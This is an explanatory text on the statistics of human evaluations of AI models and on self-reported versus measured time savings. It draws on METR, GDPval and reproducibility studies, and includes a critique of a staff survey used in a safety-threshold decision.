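The two approaches often agree. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) analysed viewers' ratings of video captions both ways and found each time that the captions' source and delay significantly affected quality ratings. Averages work best when ratings are not bunched at either end of the scale, as was the case here.

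Rank-based tests are a common compromise, but some of them also assume equal steps between scale points. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 recent papers on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data relied on this assumption. These included 61 uses of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many researchers choose because they want to avoid assuming equal steps. The test subtracts one score in each pair from the other and then ranks the differences, so it treats a drop from 4 to 3 as equal to a drop from 2 to 1.

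The firm can reasonably summarize the scores with averages if the same model leads at every level and few answers get the top score. It should publish the full distribution of scores either way.

### A model with thresholds, raters and questions

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend an ordinal mixed-effects model. It estimates the thresholds from the data instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced, and combines three influences on each score:

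chance of a score of *k* or lower = Φ(threshold *k* − model quality + rater severity + question difficulty)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance of a score of exactly 3 is the chance of 3 or lower minus the chance of 2 or lower. Syiem and Velloso explain how the thresholds relate to the scores. If 10% of scores are 1, the first threshold is about −1.28, because 10% of the bell curve lies below that point. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the other terms together.

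Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, model A's quality is 0 and model B's is 0.3. For a question of average difficulty, the chances of the lowest and highest scores are:

| Engineer | Model | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 7% | 31% |
| Average | B | 4% | 42% |
| Strict (severity 0.5) | A | 16% | 16% |
| Strict (severity 0.5) | B | 10% | 24% |

The strict engineer gives model B fewer 4s than an average engineer gives model A, but the formula attributes this to severity.

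| Term | What it absorbs in the firm's study |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | General habits, such as a reluctance to give a 4 |
| Model quality | B's lead over A, which is what the firm wants to know |
| Rater severity | An engineer who scores both models lower than colleagues do |
| Question difficulty | A question about an unusual load that both models answer badly |
| Model and rater together | An engineer who likes B's layout more than colleagues do |
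| Model and question together | A question that suits B, or one on which A happened to give a poor answer |

Howcroft and Rieser include the last two terms, which the formula above leaves out for simplicity. Without them, one engineer's taste or one lucky question counts as evidence about all engineers and all questions, and the result looks more certain than it is. A "mixed-effects" model treats the engineers and questions in the study as samples from larger groups. If a strict group read only model B's answers, the mixed-effects model still can't separate the group's strictness from the quality of those answers.

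Howcroft and Rieser tested the ordinal model on simulated ratings based on real evaluations of generated text. It was always more likely than the equal-steps version to detect a true difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the equal-steps version with 100. The simulation probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because the researchers generated the ratings with an ordinal model.

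The standard ordinal model also assumes that the underlying quality of both models' outputs varies by the same amount, so it wouldn't by itself fix Liddell and Kruschke's reversed result. Ordinal models can allow for unequal variation, which Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list as one of three reasons averages go wrong. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that results from ordinal models can in principle be reversed too, because these models replace the assumption of equal steps between ratings with one about the shape of the underlying distribution.

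### How much information 720 ratings contain

If every engineer reads every answer, the firm gets 720 correctness scores, but not 720 separate pieces of evidence. Twelve engineers who score the same bad answer will mostly give it low scores, and the twelfth low score adds little to the first eleven. Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (ratings per answer − 1) × correlation between ratings of the same answer

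The correlation here is roughly the intraclass correlation for a single rater. If it is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.4 = 5.4, and the 720 ratings provide as much information as about 133 independent ones (720/5.4).

Ignoring the design effect can make a chance difference look real. Suppose model B's average score is 0.15 higher than model A's and the scores have a variance of 0.7. Treating all 720 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.062 and a p-value of about 0.02. Allowing for the design effect raises the standard error to 0.145 and the p-value to about 0.3. A firm without a statistician can avoid most of this error by averaging the engineers' scores for each answer, subtracting A's average from B's for each question, and running a t-test on the thirty differences.

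With 720 ratings to spend, the firm would learn far more by spreading them over more questions.

| Questions | Answers | Engineers per answer | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 12 | 5.4 | 133 |
| 60 | 120 | 6 | 3.0 | 240 |
| 90 | 180 | 4 | 2.2 | 327 |
| 360 | 720 | 1 | 1.0 | 720 |

Adding engineers to the original thirty questions would soon add little information, since even an unlimited number would give the equivalent of only 60/0.4 = 150 independent ratings. The firm's reading plan, in which most answers have four readers, uses 288 ratings, equivalent to about 112 independent ones. This reduces the work by 60% while losing 16% of the information.

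These figures don't allow for engineers who favour different models. If some engineers like B's style and others don't, a small panel may happen to contain too many of one kind, and extra questions won't correct that. When every engineer scores both models on every question, the uncertainty has three parts:

variance of B's lead = *V*(questions)/*Q* + *V*(engineers)/*E* + *V*(noise)/(*Q* × *E*)

*Q* is the number of questions and *E* the number of engineers. *V*(questions) is how much B's real lead varies from question to question, and *V*(engineers) is how much it varies from engineer to engineer. With invented values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 for the three variances, the standard errors are:

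| Study | As planned | Twice the questions | Twice the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 12 engineers | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 30 questions, 3 engineers | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Doubling the questions helps more when *V*(questions)/*Q* is larger than *V*(engineers)/*E*. The firm has twelve engineers, so it should write more questions. Many of the health-care studies described earlier had only one or two raters, and they might have gained more from adding raters.

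### Statistical power

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated rating studies, using variances from real evaluations, and estimated power as the share of simulations that detected a difference they had built in. They concluded that the most typical designs are too small to detect the modest differences researchers often look for.

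Howcroft and Rieser think the situation is worse, because most researchers also analyse their ratings as if the steps on the scale were equal. In the datasets they examined, nine of twelve estimated differences between systems were smaller than three-quarters of the average distance between two thresholds. A study with 100 texts and three ratings per text had an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large only if it used an ordinal model or its ratings varied unusually little.

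The firm can estimate its own power with the variances from earlier sections, 0.3 for quality and 0.4 for noise, if it assumes that two answers to the same question are no more alike than any other two and that no engineer favours either model. The variance of B's lead on one question is then 0.6 from the answers plus 0.8/4 = 0.2 from the noise of four engineers, a total of 0.8. Over thirty questions, the standard error of B's average lead is the square root of 0.8/30, or 0.163.

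B's lead of 0.3 therefore has a p-value of about 0.07, just short of significance. If the real lead is 0.3, the firm has only a 45% chance of a significant result with thirty questions and would need about seventy for an 80% chance. It might need fewer with pairing, which helps if hard questions are hard for both models.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With thirty questions, B's measured lead has to reach 0.32 to be significant, but its real lead is 0.3, so every significant result in B's favour would exaggerate its advantage.

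To increase statistical power, Howcroft and Rieser recommend clearer instructions, more texts and raters, and an ordinal analysis. Raters agreed more closely when one of their datasets was collected again with more detailed instructions.

### Testing several criteria

The firm compares the models on fluency, correctness and usefulness. If the models were equally good on all three, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With nine criteria, as in the study of traditional Chinese medicine, it would be 37%. The real figures are probably lower, because scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together.

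The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with three tests each p-value has to be below 0.017. Sture Holm published a less strict method in 1979. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. If the firm's p-values were 0.012, 0.020 and 0.300, Bonferroni's method would accept one difference and Holm's would accept two, with the same protection against false alarms.

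The firm could also name correctness as its main criterion before anyone scores an answer, and treat the other results as supporting evidence. If it chose the main criterion after seeing the results, it could pick one that showed a difference only by chance.

### Showing that two models are equally good

"No significant difference" often just means the study was too small. Suppose B leads by 0.10 after thirty questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.42, so the models could be equal, or B could be ahead by more than the 0.3 the firm cares about.

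An equivalence test checks whether the firm can rule out a difference large enough to matter. The firm first chooses a margin, such as 0.25 points, and then tests whether B's lead is significantly below 0.25 and significantly above −0.25. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for B's lead lies entirely between those two values.

| Questions | B's lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
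|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | −0.22 to 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.37 | Undecided |
| 200 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.20 | Equivalent |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.17 | B leads, but by too little to matter |

The firm has to choose the margin before it sees the data, since almost any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. It also needs a separate check on dangerous answers, because two models can have the same average for correctness even though one receives many more 1s.

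Schnuerch and colleagues offer another way to find evidence for equality. Their method compares four descriptions of the scores: the two distributions are identical, one is shifted by a constant amount, one is higher at every level, or they cross. For each pair of descriptions, it calculates a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. A large Bayes factor in favour of identical distributions supports equality, which a high p-value can't do.

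### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

Even a careful analysis can't reveal every problem with a study, so the most direct test is to run it again. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries tried to repeat published human evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that they could use few of these evaluations.

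| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Papers found from 2018 to 2022 | 177 papers |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 papers |
| Author replied | 45 papers |
| Author supplied enough information | 20 papers, with 28 experiments |
| All the necessary details known | 15 papers, with 20 experiments |
| Chosen for repetition | 6 experiments |
| Chosen and free of known flaws | 1 experiment |

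Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers had enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation, and the number of raters was unclear in 59 of the 116. Many authors who replied had changed jobs and no longer had the files. Five of the six chosen experiments had flaws serious enough that the team gave up its original plan. It decided instead to correct and standardise a larger set of experiments, run each one twice and compare the two sets of results.

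The project excluded evaluations that needed highly specialised raters, such as doctors, or more than about $2,000 in payments. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about expert panels, which would be even harder to repeat.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from eight repeats of six experiments. Five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the same order as the original study.

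| What raters judged | Repeats | Repeats with the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about stories | 1 | 1 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1 | 1 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 2 | 2 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 1 |
| Whether text kept its meaning after a change of style | 1 | 0 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 1 | 0 |

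In *ReproHum #0087-01*, an earlier repeat study from the same project, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank three explanations for each of forty fact-checked claims. They saw similar patterns to the original study, also supporting its finding.

The more systems a study compares, the less likely a repeat is to rank them all in the same order. The change-of-style experiment compared six systems, but that alone doesn't explain its repeat's poor result. Only six of the fifteen pairs kept their order, compared with an average of 7.5 expected by chance, and the system that came first in the original study came last in the repeat.

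The experiment on scientific definitions is closest to the firm's correctness question. Two raters checked definitions for errors and could look things up online. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between systems disappeared. The organisers also had language models do the task, and their results put the systems in the original order. The organisers therefore think the original result is more likely to be right, although the models may also miss some kinds of error.

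The ranking of systems can also be more stable than their scores. In the readability experiment, the main system's average dropped from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the ranking of the three systems did not change. Such a result is more reliable for a firm that wants to know which model is better than for a firm that requires a minimum score of 4.

Belz and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between runs in 26 sets of original and repeated evaluations from 2023 to 2025. On their measure, they call values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. Of the 14 evaluations with seven or more raters, 13 had values below 23. Values averaged 16 when raters compared outputs and 23 when they scored each output separately. The two worst values came from tasks in which raters counted things, such as redundant statements. These are only associations, and the evaluations with many raters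 may also have had easier tasks.

The firm can at least make its own study repeatable. It should keep all sixty answers, the exact questions and instructions, the reading plan and every individual score somewhere they will still be available after whoever ran the study leaves.

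## Asking experts how much time they saved

The engineering firm also asks its engineers how much time each answer would have saved them. The engineers only read the answers and don't do the task, so they have to imagine how long it would take with the answer and without it. Small changes in the question's wording can change which two scenarios they compare.

### Four versions of the question

| Question | What the expert has to compare | What the reply leaves out |
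|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that this answer would save you time? | The task with the answer and without it | How much time |
| How many minutes would it save you on this task? | The same task done both ways, to the same standard | How often the task comes up |
| How many hours a week does the model save you? | A week with the model and a week without it | Whether both weeks would contain the same tasks |
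| How long would this have taken without the model? | Nothing yet, because this is half of a comparison | How long it took with the model |

Twelve engineers can all strongly agree that an answer would save them time even if each expects to save only one minute. The last question asks how long the task would have taken without the model, which people easily mistake for the time saved. If a task would have taken 60 minutes without the model and took 50 with it, the engineer saved ten minutes.

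For a single task,

time saved = unaided time − (prompting + waiting + checking + repair)

Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to check a connection unaided. With the model, the engineer spends 4 minutes writing the request, 1 waiting, 20 checking the answer and 15 correcting it, for a total of 40 minutes and a saving of 20. An engineer who mainly remembers how quickly the draft appeared might report saving nearly an hour.

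METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, notes that calculating a real speed-up requires measuring each of these activities with a detailed record, such as a screen recording. Even then, waiting is hard to classify, because an engineer who does other work in the meantime hasn't lost that time.

### GDPval's time arithmetic

OpenAI's researchers did this subtraction for GDPval, the test in which professionals compared models' work with a person's. Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task alone:

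speed-up = *H* / (*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*)

*H* is the time the expert needs without the model, *M* the time the model takes, *R* the time to review its work and *w* the probability that the work is good enough. The expert always spends *M* + *R*, and also spends *H* if the work is not good enough, which has probability 1 − *w*.

Suppose one of the firm's questions takes 60 minutes unaided, the model answers in 1 minute, a careful review takes 20 minutes, and 39% of answers are good enough. The average time with the model is 1 + 20 + 0.61 × 60 = 57.6 minutes, and the speed-up is 60/57.6, or 1.04. The engineer saves 39 minutes when the answer is good and loses 21 when it isn't, so the average saving is 2.4 minutes.

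The model breaks even when the average time with it equals *H*:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* = *H*, so *w* = (*M* + *R*)/*H* = 21/60 = 0.35

Below 35%, the engineer would do better to ignore the model. A faster model would hardly change this break-even point, because *M* is already small. Cutting the review to ten minutes would lower it to 18%, but a hurried review may miss mistakes. If one question in a hundred led to a missed mistake that wasted a day's work, the average loss would be 4.8 minutes per question, twice the gain.

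On GDPval's 220 published tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the speed-up in three ways.

| Model | *w* | Model's time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

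GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a person, but the speed-up falls to 1.12 times when the time spent reviewing and redoing the work is included. At that rate, an expert saves about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours, while GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down.

The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking until the work is good enough, and that every try has the same chance of success. The researchers think this understates the time saved, since people improve their requests and review faster with practice. But it could also overstate the time saved. If the model always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest, a second try adds another review without improving the result.

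The researchers measured the review times with software, but the experts who wrote the tasks reported *H* themselves. Other professionals checked those reports and corrected errors, but the researchers acknowledge that the reported times could still be too high or too low. The table below shows GPT-5's 1.12 recalculated with one input changed at a time.

| Changed input | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The tasks really took 291 minutes | 1.00 |
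| The tasks took 569 minutes, an average given elsewhere in the paper for the same 220 tasks | 1.24 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 |
| Only clear wins over the human count as good enough (*w* = 0.355) | 1.08 |
| Losses that experts later called acceptable also count as good enough (*w* = 0.68) | 1.67 |

If the experts overestimated their own times by 39%, GPT-5 saved no time. Review time is also uncertain, because the graders were reading an unfamiliar request and comparing at least two pieces of work. Someone reviewing one draft for their own project would probably be quicker. The choice of *w* makes the largest difference, because "better than a professional's version" is a stricter standard than "good enough to use".

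Using averages also overstates the speed-up, because the model fails more often on tasks that take longer to redo. GDPval's win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. In an invented example, half the tasks take 60 minutes and the model succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take 748 minutes and it succeeds on 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up is only 1.02.

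Newer models do much better. With the same review time, the 84.9% of wins and ties that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 would give a speed-up of about 2.3. But even a model that never failed could reach a speed-up of only 404/113.5, or about 3.6, if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking its work.

### When people change what they do

GDPval keeps the task fixed, but a question about hours saved per week covers a changing mix of tasks, because people take on different work once they have a model. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who used to write four documents and make four program changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a program change but doesn't speed up documents. The programmer still splits the day equally between the two and now finishes four documents and eight changes.

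| Work being compared | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work: 4 documents, 4 changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| The new day's work: 4 documents, 8 changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

Both gains are correct answers to "How much faster are you with AI?" The gain in value lies between them and depends on how much the four extra changes are worth. In a second example, AI cuts the time for a program change from five hours to one. The gain is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new work. The gain in value is 124% if value is the square root of the product of documents and changes. The order of the three figures depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing how much AI speeds up each task. METR warns that the order could reverse in practice.

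The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Kwa, a METR researcher, gives examples from his own office, including a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on each other. An engineer at the firm might use a model to compare ten bolt layouts instead of the usual two, and truthfully say that the comparison would have taken six more hours by hand. The firm hasn't saved six hours, because nobody would have compared all ten layouts by hand.

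In January 2026, a METR researcher used transcripts of seven technical staff working with a coding tool to estimate how much time it saved them. The estimated time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with the tool (METR, 2026). The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the real gain was substantially lower.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

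Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about value and speed separately, and defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

For one value question, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". For another, they imagined that their team replaced them with equally skilled people who had no AI, and answered "how many copies of you would it need to hire". For a third, they gave a fraction of value, so someone who answered "two months" to the first question should have answered about one half. For the speed question, they reported how AI had changed the time their tasks took.

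The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median for speed was 3 times. In a 40-hour week, a speed answer of 3 means the same tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI. A value answer of 2 means 80 hours of unaided work would have been worth as much. METR had expected an even wider gap. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, their speed figure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if AI speeds up nothing else and the website is barely useful.

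METR also compared answers across questions to check their consistency. Answers to the value questions correlated moderately. METR had designed the months and fraction questions to match, but they gave noticeably different results. METR gave respondents penalty points for suspicious answers, such as when their months and copies answers differed by a factor of three, or when they reported more experience with AI agents than with language models in general. It removed ten of the original 359 people for having too many points. Only about a third of respondents had none.

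Consistent answers can still be wrong, just as raters who share a bias can agree on a wrong rating. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims about AI agents that METR found hard to believe. A fifth did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

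METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in METR's early-2025 experiment had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, which could bias the results in either direction. METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. That is consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the benefit.

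### Satisfaction and time saved

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they like the tool. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared satisfaction ratings with time-saving estimates from engineers at the bank BNY Mellon. A survey asked the engineers to rate their satisfaction with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and to answer the question "On average, how much time is saved with GitHub Copilot per week?" The five possible answers ran from no savings to more than two hours.

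Of the engineers who replied, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Among the 2,754 who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was 0.34, so satisfaction accounts for about 12% of the variation in reported savings. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied even though they reported saving half an hour or less. More than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

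The answer options probably weakened the correlation somewhat. Someone who saved two and a half hours had to choose the same option as someone who saved ten, and most satisfaction scores were near the top of the scale. Still, the engineers had other reasons to like the tool. In interviews, some said they interrupted colleagues less often and no longer had to search the web for help. If the firm's engineers strongly agree that an answer "would save me time", some may just mean that they liked the answer.

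### The climate scientists' estimates

Asking for a number of hours doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists wrote a report of about 8,000 words on the stability of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents, with help from an assistant based on Google's Gemini. The software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work in total. Afterwards, the scientists estimated that a comparable report would have taken between 100 and over 200 person-hours without AI.

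Dividing these figures gives a speed-up of roughly two to four. But 31% of the scientists chose "more than 10 times" when they answered a multiple-choice question about speed. Ten times the logged total is 465 hours, more than twice the 200-hour estimate. Some may have meant far more than 200 hours, and others may have been thinking of particular steps, such as finding papers, instead of the whole report.

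The logged time is also uncertain. The software stopped counting after 15 minutes without activity, and it didn't record reading or discussion elsewhere. It logged about three and a half hours per scientist. If they spent an equal amount of time outside the tool, the total would be 93 hours, and the lowest estimate would imply almost no time saved.

The study had no group working without AI, so nobody knows how long an unaided group would have taken or whether it would have written the same report. All the scientists also co-authored the paper. Buck and colleagues cite published figures, including a median of 1,139 hours for a systematic meta-analysis, but acknowledge that these aren't directly comparable.

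### A safety decision based on sixteen replies

Companies use surveys like these in safety decisions as well as in marketing. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under its safety policy at the time, a model that could do this required stronger precautions. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule this out. In the system card, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that its decision "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

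Sixteen people took part. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, rather than how much time it saved. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that they had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported a result of 0 out of 16.

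The staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all sixteen gave an estimate, removing one 700% answer would lower the mean to about 115%. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count how long their new tasks would have taken without AI, which would inflate the estimates.

Anthropic included the result in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey.

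- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported 0 out of 16.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. A label above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. Someone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" had no such chance to correct it.
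- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's earlier research had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work accurately.

METR considered the coarse answer options and the doubts about people's judgement significant, and the other problems minor. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure on staff. It also found that one of the five people did not directly answer the question a second time, and in its original review it objected that Anthropic had counted this missing reply as a "no".

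METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the Risk Report's evidence alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it requested no redactions.

After seeing the criticisms, Anthropic was due to clarify in the Risk Report that one person hadn't answered, and METR updated its review on the assumption that it would. METR also recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

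Anthropic's next staff poll was larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that 130 research staff took part and that their median estimate was about four times as much output. Anthropic ran the poll in March 2026, before METR published its review, so the larger sample was probably not a response to it. The rise in the median from twice to four times as productive doesn't establish a trend, because the people, the model and the question may all have changed.

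Around the same time, Anthropic said that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa explains that the two figures measure different things, since progress also depends on computing power. A rough formula he cites implies that each researcher's output would have to rise about 3.5 times to double the pace. The poll's median, taken at face value, would exceed that. Kwa thinks self-reports should be adjusted downward. He uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to estimate a gain of about 2.5 times, with considerable uncertainty.

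Webull reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, still didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but had become less confident of this. In a November securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### The firm's time questions

The firm can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking for times and doing the subtraction itself. It also has to say what "without the model" means. Epoch AI does this carefully in instructions for a language model that estimates programming time. The instructions specify one experienced engineer who works alone, uses ordinary software and a web browser but no AI tools, and has to produce exactly the same change to the program.

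The firm's version could have two parts:

> Before you open the answers: how many minutes would you need to answer this question yourself, to a standard you would sign off on, using the design standards, your usual software and a web browser, but no language model?
>
> After you have checked each answer: how many more minutes would you need to bring it up to the same standard?

The engineer should estimate the unaided time before seeing the answer, so that a polished answer doesn't make the task look easier or harder than it is. The firm can record the checking time with software, as OpenAI did, and add a few minutes for writing the request. If an answer is useless, the engineer enters the full unaided time again, which makes the saving negative. Engineers asked only for "time saved" might never report that loss.

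An error in the estimate of unaided time doesn't affect the comparison between models. Suppose an engineer guesses that a task would take 60 minutes unaided, and would need 45 minutes in total with model A's answer and 35 with model B's. The savings are 15 and 25 minutes, so B saves 10 minutes more. If the task would really have taken 40 minutes unaided, the savings are −5 and 5, and the difference is still 10. But using model A would then take longer than working unaided, and model B would save so little time that the firm might not want to pay for it.

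The estimate of how long work takes without AI therefore matters most when the firm is deciding whether to buy a model, and it is likely to become less accurate as people stop working unaided. METR (2026) found that a growing share of software developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. An engineer who hasn't checked a connection without AI for a year will have little basis for estimating how long it takes.

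## Checking reported time savings against measured time

Researchers can check people's estimates of time saved by also timing the work. Programming has the most evidence of this kind, followed by medicine.

### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real bugs and improvements they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to work without AI if they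 didn't expect it to help.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI for a task that takes 100 without |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 76 |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 80 |
| Recorded times | 119 |

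Outsiders did even worse. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and METR checked some of these times against screen recordings. So the same people who recorded longer times with AI also believed that AI had saved them time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none of them saw the effect of AI directly.

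In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting and reviewing output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes.

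METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is that the developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to keep using it when it was slowing them down. The other four are that the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. These explanations are tentative, because sixteen developers are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

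The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code. It does not show how today's much stronger models affect programmers' speed, and METR noted at the time that people working on new or unfamiliar projects might benefit. It is still good evidence that experienced professionals can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, even after weeks of using it.

### What 246 tasks can show

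Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on the calculation. The 34% simply compares the average times, and is probably too high because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be longer. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The other two figures correct for this difference, with 19% being the slowdown on a typical task and 24% the slowdown in total hours.

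The typical effect on a task can differ from the effect on total time. In an invented example, two tasks each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, one takes half as long (30 minutes) and the other takes twice as long (120 minutes). The halving and doubling cancel out, so the typical effect is zero, but the total time rises by 25%, from 120 minutes to 150. In METR's data, the gap between 19% and 24% arises mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI.

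The evidence that the developers overestimated AI's help is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo's method, which allows for the small number of developers, gives an interval from just below zero to 42%. A 20% saving is far outside both intervals.

The data also can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is so wide because developers did each task only once, as a smaller invented example shows.

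| Minutes taken | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Tasks on which AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | – |
| With AI, one possibility | 65 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 0 |
| With AI, another possibility | 85 | 65 | 75 | 75 | 2 |

If a study times each task either with AI or without it, but not both, the same set of times can result whether or not AI speeds up most tasks. An average slowdown therefore doesn't rule out that AI helped on most of them.

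### METR's second trial

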